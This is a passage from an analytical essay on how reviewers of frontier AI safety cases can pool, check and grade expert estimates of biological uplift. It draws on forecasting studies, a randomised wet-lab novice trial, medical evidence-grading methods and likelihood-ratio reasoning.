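Pooling the same expert answers in different ways gives an uplift of between 2 and 4.8 points. All the results are below the threshold of 5, but if the highest answer had been 28 instead of 25, the mean would have been 5.1. The median would have stayed at 2 even if the highest answer had been 90. That stability is useful if the highest answer is a mistake, but dangerous if that expert has noticed something the others missed.

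A developer should commit to a method for combining the experts' estimates before seeing them, because otherwise it can choose the method that gives the result it prefers. An equally weighted mean doesn't show when experts rely on the same evidence. Six of the ten experts cited the same study, so estimates that draw on it carry 60 per cent of the weight in the mean.

Pooling the experts' whole distributions keeps more of the information. SaferAI does this by drawing from one expert at a time, with each equally likely. If every invented expert were certain of her figure, the pooled distribution would give a 20 per cent chance of an uplift of 5 points or more. The experts' ranges would change that number, since the microbiologist allows for 8 points and the expert who answered 10 may allow for 3. Even so, a 20 per cent chance of crossing the threshold gives a very different impression from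 a median of 2.

The safety case should therefore report all ten answers with their ranges, from both rounds if there were two. If it has room for only one sentence, it could state that ten experts estimated an uplift of 0 to 25 points, with a median of 2, and that the highest estimate came from the only expert who had compared novices with and without the model.

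## Checking expert judgment against what happened

None of the pooling methods can show which of the ten invented experts was right. That requires comparing experts' answers with a measured result. If experts are well calibrated, their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 90 of every 100 true values should fall inside their 90 per cent ranges. One comparison can't establish calibration, but it can reveal a large error and its direction. Researchers have made several such comparisons for AI and biology, and the experts' estimates were too high in some and too low in others.

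### Forecasts of test scores

For the Forecasting Research Institute study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The experts' median answer was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent when they assumed that an AI model had matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

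Most participants did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, months after the survey.

Forecasts from 2022 contained a similar error. That year, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that now have answers. On four questions about AI benchmarks, the experts had given the results that occurred an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance to one of those results, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

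The four misses on AI are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI progress would probably have missed all four. The forecasters also overestimated progress in at least one other technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50.

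Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than simply extending the current trend. A developer who wants to predict when models will pass a benchmark should probably extrapolate the trend before convening a panel.

### The Active Site trial

A model that outscores virologists on written questions might still be little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, the largest of its kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic,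 Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The main measure of success, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

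Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 per cent), and so did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The invented leaf claim is stated in percentage points. Success was 1.4 points lower with the models, and a standard calculation from the counts gives an interval from about −10 to +7. Because that interval extends above the invented threshold of 5 points, a developer could not use this result to show that uplift was below the threshold, even if it were releasing one of the models in the trial.

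The trial was less informative than its designers had planned because so few people finished. They had chosen its size by assuming success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggest that the models gave some help. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group got through. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on this analysis after seeing how few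 people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Even so, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the models gave no help.

The participants may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of training, and 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing cell culture is an obvious thing to ask about. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it did not measure whether a novice could carry out a whole project.

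### What the forecasters had predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were available. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The differences in the last column are simple subtractions.

| | Success with internet only | Success with models | Difference |
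|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The superforecasters came closest on both success rates, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result.

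The virologists misjudged how hard their own work is for beginners more than they misjudged the AI. They expected almost a third of beginners to succeed without a model, over four times the actual share. Their median forecast for beginners with a model was 10 percentage points higher, an increase only slightly larger than the superforecasters', though a difference between two medians is only a rough guide to the uplift that individual forecasters had in mind. A safety case that quoted only the virologists' 40 per cent forecast for beginners with a model would make them look badly wrong about AI.

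The trial's designers had misjudged the uplift by more than any of these groups, assuming almost 22 points when they planned the trial. They had also expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. So even with laboratory experience, they could not reliably predict even which tasks would stop a novice.

In these studies, experts expected AI test scores to rise more slowly than they did and overestimated how much AI would help people in practice. A reviewer therefore can't correct experts' estimates by assuming that they always underrate AI. That adjustment would have improved the forecasts of the virology test but made the forecasts of the trial worse. The novices in the trial could use o3, the model that matched the top virologists on the test, which suggests that the test was a poor proxy for how much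 a model could help a beginner in mid-2025.

After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters reconsidered the chance that humans would cause a large outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Their estimates of how this risk would change with future trial results also moved closer together. But they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, so some of that agreement may come from a tendency to move towards the middle of the group, as members of Delphi panels also do.

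In the earlier survey, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if a model matched the top virologists. A model had done so by the time of the later survey, yet the median forecaster's estimate was back at 0.3 per cent, even though the definition of an outbreak also counted a trillion dollars of damage. Different people answered the two surveys, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. But a safety case should still be cautious about relying on what experts say they would believe after a future test result.

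### Help at a computer and help in a laboratory

In February 2026, the same month as the Active Site paper, Zhang, Knight and colleagues reported a very different result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with models beat experts without them.

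The study has weaknesses. Ten people without a science background did the written questions, alternating between working with and without models, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. But these weaknesses can't easily explain such a large effect. Better models can't explain the contrast with the laboratory trial either, because both studies used many of the same models, including o3 and versions of Gemini 2.5.

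The obvious explanation is that laboratory work requires manual skill and judgment that a chatbot can't teach through text. This explanation fits the Active Site trial, where participants in both arms rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

Later evidence complicates this explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND. They looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection and then join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of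 them succeeded, so hands-on skill appeared to be the main obstacle.

The notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56). The 29 may have been more capable in general, so the others might not have done as well even with the right pieces. Still, much of the failure happened before the manual work began, at a step where a model should have been useful but often gave bad advice.

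Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they think future trials could find more uplift. The forecasters had expected little change. Their median forecast was that 7 per cent of the model group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent if it were repeated in 2030. If Rodriguez and colleagues are right about the cause, those forecasts may turn out too low, which would mean the experts had overcorrected.

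Developers' later trials have not settled whether expert judgment is accurate. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with and without a model. Specialists who did not know whether a plan's writer had used the model scored the plan's accuracy and estimated its chance of success. The researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological plans. The blinding is a strength, but the participants carried out none of the plans, so the outcome is still an expert's estimate and the study can't show whether experts judge such plans correctly.

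Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial that also tested only written plans. It compared novices using Reflection's new model with novices using another company's model, Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant and included one large outlier, yet Reflection concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift". The trial can't support this conclusion, because a small study can miss a real difference between two models, and two models that help equally could both help a great deal. Reflection was still in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

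### Medicine's record

Doctors have compared expert advice with trial results for much longer, and some of the best-known cases concern heart attacks. For *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials and recommendations of clinical experts*, Antman, Lau and colleagues (1992) pooled the trials of each treatment, updating the result whenever a new trial appeared. They then compared these running results with what experts recommended in textbooks and review articles at the time.

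The experts' advice was often years behind the evidence. By the 1970s, the pooled trials showed that drugs that dissolve blood clots saved lives after a heart attack, but most experts did not recommend them for routine use until well into the 1980s. Many also kept recommending lidocaine to prevent dangerous heart rhythms, although trials had not shown that it reduced deaths. This is a reason for an AI panel to search for trials first and give every member the results, since an expert's estimate may not reflect the latest trial.

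The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) exposed a different mistake, which was to assume that drugs that suppress a risk factor also prevent deaths. Heart attack survivors who had frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors prescribed them widely to prevent deaths. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported in *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

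The doctors could confirm on a monitor, in every patient, that the drugs suppressed the extra beats. They could not check in the same way whether fewer extra beats meant fewer deaths. When a patient on the drugs died, the heart disease was enough to explain it, so only a comparison group could show that the drugs were killing people. An AI developer is in a similar position if it can check its model's benchmark scores every day but has never compared them with what people do with the model's help.

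Both examples are famous because the experts were wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often experts are wrong. But they show that many experts can share a mistake for years, even after treating thousands of patients.

### Weighting experts by their accuracy

If some experts judge better than others, it seems wasteful to give them all equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known alternative, the classical model. The analyst first asks the experts seed questions, to which only the analyst knows the answers. For each question, every expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. The analyst uses these values to calculate two scores for each expert.

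The calibration score measures how well an expert's ranges match the truth. The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, and for a well-calibrated expert the truth falls into them with probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst counts the shares *s* of the *N* true answers that actually fell into each, and calculates the mismatch between the two:

*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

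The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

*C* = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2*N* × *I*(*s*, *p*))

Here χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, which approximates how the mismatch varies by chance. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that chance is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the information score rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst sets a scale that covers all the experts' answers and works out the share *r*ᵢ of that scale that each of the expert's four intervals takes up. The information score is the average over all questions of

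Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ)

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. The information score is zero for an expert who spreads probability evenly over the scale. Analysts usually also set a minimum calibration score and give zero weight to experts who fall below it.

Suppose that two members of the invented panel, the microbiologist who answered 2 points and the expert who answered 10, each answer ten seed questions. For simplicity, assume that the microbiologist's values divide each question's scale into parts of 20, 20, 30 and 30 per cent, and that the other expert's values divide it into parts of 30, 10, 10 and 50 per cent.

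| | Microbiologist | Expert who answered 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each of the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| Calibration × information | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 73% | 27% |

The second expert gave much narrower ranges, but four of the ten true answers fell outside them, when about one should have. If the experts' distributions for the uplift have means of 2 and 10 points, equal weights give a pooled mean of 6, which is above the threshold of 5, while performance weights give 4.1, which is below it. If two more true answers had fallen outside the second expert's ranges, one above and one below, that expert's weight would have dropped below 1 per cent. A developer that uses this method has to accept that whether its claim holds might depend on a couple of seed questions.

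The model has to be tested on different questions from those used to set the weights. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 professional studies. When all the seed questions were used both to set the weights and to test them, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 studies. When 80 per cent of the questions were used to set the weights and the rest to test them, performance weights still did better in 26 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. That result would be very unlikely if the two methods were equally good.

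However, the advantage came from narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated. That trade-off may suit someone planning a budget, but it is harder to accept in a safety case, where a range that is too narrow can leave out the possibility of serious harm.

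*Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) also summarises a dispute over whether seed questions measure the right skill. Bolger and Rowe object that someone who knows little about the subject but expresses uncertainty well can outscore an overconfident expert, and that this skill may not carry over to the question of interest. Cooke replies that the weights are supposed to reward calibration, and that he sees no reason why it should not carry over. The argument was still going after 25 years, which Rae and Alexander take as a sign of how hard it is to study experts' accuracy.

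They favour a simple average. If the truth lies between two estimates, their errors partly cancel, and the average is closer to the truth than an expert picked at random would be expected to be. If both estimates are on the same side of the truth, the average does only as well as a random pick would be expected to do. In the Active Site trial, the superforecasters' median of 16 per cent and the virologists' 40 per cent were both above the true figure of 5.2 per cent. Their average, 28 per cent, is wrong by 22.8 percentage points, which is also the mean of the two groups' errors.

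Equal weights are probably the better default for most AI safety cases, but seed questions are still worth asking, and their scores worth publishing beside the estimates. A developer can draw many of these questions from its unpublished test results, such as how many of 20 volunteers completed a harmless laboratory task last month. If an expert's ranges miss most of those answers, reviewers have some reason to doubt the ranges that expert gave in the safety case.

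### Which questions experts can answer

Rae and Alexander give several reasons why an expert might forecast better than other people. She might have information that others lack, understand the causes at work, or simply be good at forecasting. They find little support for the idea that experts have better information about rare accidents, because nobody has seen enough examples. Experience does not help much either unless the expert finds out how earlier judgments turned out. Without that feedback, experts tend to give narrower ranges than lay people but are no more accurate. Rae and Alexander think expert judgment may deserve special standing where specific causes are well understood, as when an engineer calculates whether a loaded structure will stand.

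This helps explain the virologists' forecasts. A virologist finds out within days whether a cell culture has survived and, if it died, usually learns why, so her explanation of a failed experiment deserves considerable trust. She rarely watches dozens of untrained people work without supervision, so her job would not correct a mistaken belief about how many of them would succeed. In reflections on the trial published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, a co-investigator counts the new baseline for novices among the trial's main benefits. An expert estimating uplift on similar tasks can now start from a measured 6.6 per cent instead of a guess that might have been 30 per cent.

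Estimates of how much a model will help a person deserve less trust than explanations of why an experiment failed, but they can improve because trials can check them. The estimates also go out of date. According to METR's account, developers released four new frontier models during the Active Site trial, so an expert who was right about the models of 2025 might be wrong about those of 2026.

Estimates of the probability of a catastrophe are the hardest to check against what happened. If 2028 passes without a large human-caused epidemic, the expert who put the chance of one at 0.3 per cent will have given 99.7 per cent to the actual outcome, and the expert who said 1.5 per cent will have given it 98.5 per cent. That would favour the first expert by a factor of only 1.01. Even 100 years without such an epidemic would favour her by a factor of only about 3.4, assuming that the risk stayed constant.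 A reviewer also cannot identify the better judge from the experts' records on easier questions. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and views on long-term risks.

For risks like these, Rae and Alexander think that an expert's number is in practice an endorsement of the design and the process behind it, and they would rather have experts describe a risk than quantify it. A developer that has promised to keep a risk below a stated probability still needs some numbers, but it can ask its experts for more than a number. In the invented case, the microbiologist failed nine of her 12 stand-in tasks. Her account of what went wrong, and of whether the model's advice caused it, rests on what she saw and on causes she understands. Until someone compares novices who use the model with novices who don't, reviewers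 can learn more from those nine failures than from her estimate of 2 points.

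## Grading how far a judgment supports a claim

Once reviewers have an expert's estimate and know what it is based on, they have to decide how much it supports the claim. They could adapt GRADE's certainty ratings, which normally apply to bodies of research rather than expert estimates. Or they could ask how much more likely the expert would be to give that estimate if the claim were true than if it were false.

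### Where the rating starts

Researchers have adapted GRADE before, for instance to animal studies in *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence*. The most useful precedent for AI is *Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening*, a review for the European Commission that rated results from computer models as well as from studies. Like an expert, such a model combines several inputs, some of them weak, into a single figure. The reviewers gave each modelled result the same starting certainty as the least certain body of evidence behind its main inputs.

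Safety case reviewers could apply the same rule to experts' estimates, although this would be an adaptation, not official GRADE guidance. An estimate based on a randomised study would start at high, and one based on observations without a comparison group would start at low. An estimate that needed both would also start at low. An estimate with no stated basis would get no rating, and the reviewer would treat the claim as if that expert had not answered.

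Starting every expert's estimate at very low would repeat the old hierarchies' mistake of giving well-founded estimates the same rank as hunches, although it would be simpler. An estimate extrapolated from a trial of something else starts at high, which may look generous, but it then drops a level or two because of the extrapolation.

Experts' experience can also serve as evidence. Schünemann (2021) reports in *GRADE notes* that the panel on blood clots in children had little or no usable evidence for 12 of its 26 questions, so it surveyed its members about their cases and outcomes, not their opinions. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Core GRADE 5* that clinical experience alone can supply very low certainty evidence, which they consider better than deciding on no evidence.

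### Five reasons to lower it

Bias in an expert's judgment is likely to come from her interests, her memory or how someone asked the question. The direction of the bias matters to the rating. If a developer pays an expert who then reports a low uplift, her answer fits her interest, so a reviewer has reason to lower the rating unless the pooled estimate stays the same without her answer.

Indirectness will usually lower the grade of an AI estimate more than any other factor. In medicine, a difference between the patients studied and those in question often doesn't lower the grade at all, because Guyatt and colleagues regard true differences in relative effect between such groups as uncommon. A drug that halves a risk in men, for example, will probably come close to halving it in women. But nobody can assume that a result for one version of an AI model will hold that closely for another.

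The covid-19 antibody drugs are a better comparison. Trials in 2020 and 2021 found that sotrovimab, and a combination of casirivimab and imdevimab, reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variant spread, with a changed spike protein, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised it much less well. Nobody had run trials in patients with the new variant. The old trials had been well conducted, but because the virus had changed, the WHO panel concluded that they had become very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the drugs.

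AI models change in a similar way, and for an inability argument this usually means that old evidence understates the risk. A study that found no uplift from last year's model gives limited reassurance about a more capable successor, whereas a finding of uplift is still fairly good evidence that the successor would help at least as much, unless its safeguards have improved. Reviewers should therefore lower the rating by default when an expert argues from an older model's failures, and probably by two levels if the task was also a proxy.

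Indirect evidence can still provide moderate certainty. Guyatt and colleagues describe a review of heart valves for patients on kidney dialysis. Patients with mechanical valves need long-term anticoagulants, which can cause bleeding, but the studies comparing valves gave only very low certainty evidence about this risk. The reviewers therefore used five randomised trials of the anticoagulant warfarin in other patients, which found that it roughly tripled the rate of bleeding. They lowered the rating for indirectness but still had moderate certainty evidence, because they had good reason to expect warfarin to cause bleeding in dialysis patients too. An AI expert who extrapolates should likewise have to explain why the evidence applies to the new case.

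To judge imprecision, a reviewer should use either the range the expert states or the range around the data she used, whichever is wider. Otherwise an overconfident expert could turn an inconclusive study into a precise estimate by stating a narrow range.

Disagreement between experts should lower the rating only if nobody can explain it. Two experts who had different information may both be reasoning well, and the reviewer should then examine what each of them knew. If they had the same information and cannot say which assumption divides them, the reviewer has grounds to lower the rating by one level.

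Selective reporting of expert judgments is the counterpart of publication bias. A developer might convene two panels and publish only one panel's estimates, drop an expert after seeing her answer, or reword the question until the estimates fall. Readers could not detect any of this from the published figures. The developer could rule most of it out by giving an outside body the question, the list of experts and the pooling method before anyone answers.

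### What might raise it

The best reason to raise a rating is an expert's proven record on similar questions. An expert whose ranges contained the true answer as often as they should have on questions about novices in laboratories has earned some extra trust on similar questions, but very little on the chance of an epidemic. It seems sensible to raise the rating by at most one level, because even a good record covers a limited number of questions.

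An estimate that goes against the expert's interests arguably also deserves a higher grade, much as GRADE can raise its rating of evidence when hidden differences would have shrunk the effect. If an employee with shares in the company reports a large uplift, her financial interest is unlikely to explain her answer, because it would have pushed the figure down.

Seniority and confidence should not raise a rating, and neither should unanimity, because shared mistakes produce unanimous panels quite easily.

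### Grading the invented panel

Six of the ten invented experts relied on the same study of an earlier model. Suppose it was a well-run randomised study, also invented, in which 200 novices attempted a harmless stand-in task. Twenty of 100 succeeded with web search alone and 21 of 100 with the model, an uplift of 1 percentage point (95 per cent confidence interval about −10 to +12). In the table, the panel's median estimate of 2 points counts as support for the claim that the uplift is below 5 points.

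| Step | What the reviewer finds | Change | Rating so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Most of the estimates rest on one randomised study | – | High |
| Bias | The developer paid the microbiologist, but the median is 2 with or without her | None | High |
| Indirectness | The study used an earlier model and a stand-in task | Down two | Low |
| Imprecision | The study's interval runs from −10 to +12, across the threshold | Down one | Very low |
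| Inconsistency | Experts disagree, but different observations and assumptions explain why | None | Very low |
| Selective reporting | All ten answers are public; the developer has yet to say whether it ran other panels | None so far | Very low |
| Reasons to raise | No expert has a record on similar questions | None | Very low |

The experts' disagreement about how much the newer model has improved already lowers the rating for indirectness, so lowering it again for inconsistency would penalise the same problem twice. A developer that lowered the rating only one level for indirectness would end with a rating of low instead of very low, and would then have to explain why so little could have changed between the two models.

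The observations of the two beginners who succeeded with the model start at low certainty and drop for bias, because the beginners had already practised, and for imprecision, because there were only two. The benchmark score of 48 per cent is for the release model, but written answers are a proxy and nobody has compared the scores with laboratory results. So the developer has very low certainty evidence both for and against its claim. A randomised study of the release model with about 1,100 attempts in each group could provide moderate certainty evidence, though its use of a stand-in task would remain its main weakness.

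Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council explains in *Assessing certainty of evidence* that the rating can't fall below "very low", however many faults reviewers find. Most expert judgments about frontier AI will probably get that rating, so it will not help anyone choose between them.

### How much likelier is the evidence if the claim is true?

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) takes a different approach, developed for safety cases in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It distinguishes confidence in a claim from confidence that the evidence justifies the claim. A reviewer who was 95 per cent sure of a claim before reading the panel's report, and is still 95 per cent sure afterwards, has learned nothing from the panel.

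They therefore recommend confirmation measures, which express how far a piece of evidence changes one's confidence. One comes from the codebreaking work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing in the Second World War:

Good(*C*, *E*) = log [P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | ¬*C*)]

*C* is the claim, *E* is the evidence, and ¬*C* is the counterclaim that the claim is false. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, a reviewer multiplies the odds she gave the claim before seeing the evidence by this ratio to get the odds she should give it afterwards.

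Suppose a reviewer thinks a panel like the invented one would produce a median this low 60 per cent of the time if the claim were true and the uplift were below 5 points, and 30 per cent of the time if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2. If she started at even odds, she should now give the claim odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. Suppose also that a proper trial would support the claim 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent of the time if it were false. A favourable trial result would then have a likelihood ratio of 8, which would take her from even odds to 89 per cent.

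| Confidence before | After the panel (ratio 2) | After the trial (ratio 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 67% |
| 50% | 67% | 89% |
| 80% | 89% | 97% |

A reviewer who starts at 80 per cent confidence ends at 89 per cent after considering the panel's judgment, and so does one who starts at 50 per cent and considers the trial result. If readers see only the final 89 per cent, they cannot tell how much of that confidence came from the evidence, so a safety case should also report the likelihood ratio.

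The strength of a piece of evidence depends largely on how likely it would be if the counterclaim were true. A model's failure on a hacking test, for example, is weak evidence that it can't hack if the testers prompted it carelessly, because a capable model might have failed too and the likelihood ratio could be close to 1. DeepMind's external reviewers also considered how likely the evidence would be under the counterclaim when they chose their verbal ratings of "moderate" and "weak".

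Bloomfield and Rushby also separate a claim about something measured from a claim about something useful. They illustrate the difference with American aircraft in the Second World War. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the engines were nevertheless the part to armour, because planes with badly damaged engines had not come back to be counted. Likewise, "the panel's median was 2" is a measured claim, and the likelihood ratio should describe how well the panel's answer supports the useful claim that "the uplift is below 5".

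The reviewer can include evidence against the claim in the same calculation. Suppose the ratio of 2 covers the other nine experts, and she then considers the two beginners separately. She thinks two successes after two failures would have a 10 per cent chance if the uplift were below 5 and a 30 per cent chance if it were higher, a ratio of one third. If she starts from even odds, the combined odds are 2 × 1/3, or 2 to 3, and her confidence falls to 40 per cent. One expert's observation outweighs nine estimates here because it bears directly on the question.

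All of these probabilities are themselves judgments, which is the method's main weakness. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument about cyberattacks. They found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, but thought the attempt led to better safety cases. Reviewers who dislike precise figures can use a verbal scale that Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, where "very confident" means 0.99, "confident" 0.9, "neutral" 0.5 and "surprised" 0.1. A reviewer who moves from neutral to confident has implicitly used a likelihood ratio of 9.

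Words alone can also mislead. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) cites the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. As an example of numbers misleading people, it cites the Challenger disaster. Engineers had serious doubts about the space shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

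Reviewers should also choose a measure in advance, because different measures can rank the same evidence differently. John Maynard Keynes's measure, log [P(*C* | *E*) / P(*C*)], compares probabilities, whereas Good's compares odds. With logarithms to base 10, evidence that raises confidence from 50 to 90 per cent scores 0.26 on Keynes's measure and 0.95 on Good's. Evidence that raises it from 1 to 5 per cent scores 0.70 on Keynes's and 0.72 on Good's, so only Good's measure ranks the first piece of evidence as stronger.

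### Ten experts who have read the same study

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the claim is true. Suppose one expert's low estimate is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Low estimates from ten independent experts would then have a combined ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which would take a reviewer from even odds to 98 per cent confidence in the claim. But six of the invented experts used the same study, and if that study is misleading, it has probably misled all six.

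A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose each expert's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two experts have correlation *r*. The average of *n* estimates then has an error variance of

(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *m* independent experts, the variance would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

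Ten experts whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent experts. Enlarging the panel hardly helps, because a hundred such experts count as 1.98 and the limit is 1/*r*, which is 2. If the correlation were 0.2, ten experts would count as 3.6. As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the ten experts' combined likelihood ratio from 58 to 1.5 raised to the power 1.8, or about 2.1, and the reviewer ends at 68 per cent instead of 98. Giving the whole panel a ratio of about 2 is therefore less harsh than it looks.

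The *r* in this formula is the correlation between the experts' errors. Reviewers can't work it out from how closely the estimates agree, since experts may agree because they are right. Seed questions would give some indication by showing whether the experts tend to err in the same direction. Without them, a reviewer can only check the forms to see who used which sources, and try several values of *r*.

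Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example for two pieces of evidence that each justify 49 per cent confidence alone. Together they justify 74 per cent if they are independent, 49 per cent if they address exactly the same doubts, and 98 per cent if they address entirely different doubts.

New evidence usually adds more when it is of a different kind from the evidence already collected. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) show that a second piece of evidence adds most when we would not expect it from the first piece alone, but would expect it if we also knew the claim was true. Someone who has seen software pass many tests will expect it to pass another, so a different method, such as analysing the code without running it, would add more. Likewise, after five of a study's six readers have given low estimates, a low estimate from a seventh adds little. The developer would learn more by paying someone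 to watch novices use the model.

### How well raters agree

GRADE's reasons for lowering certainty work as a checklist, so a reviewer who follows it has to consider selective reporting even if nothing in the safety case suggests it. Assigning a likelihood ratio involves no such prompt, and a reviewer could choose a ratio of 8 without wondering whether a second panel went unreported. But the checklist has no entry for experts who share sources, and small faults don't affect the rating if none of them seems serious enough to lower it by a level.

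*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013) measured how consistently people apply GRADE. In the study, 25 trained raters assessed the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, reliability rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among students of research methods and from 0.27 to 0.72 among members of the GRADE Working Group. Even the Working Group members, who knew the system best, agreed poorly when they relied on intuition. With four raters, reliability reached 0.84 and 0.79. It did not improve when pairs discussed their ratings and submitted a joint one.

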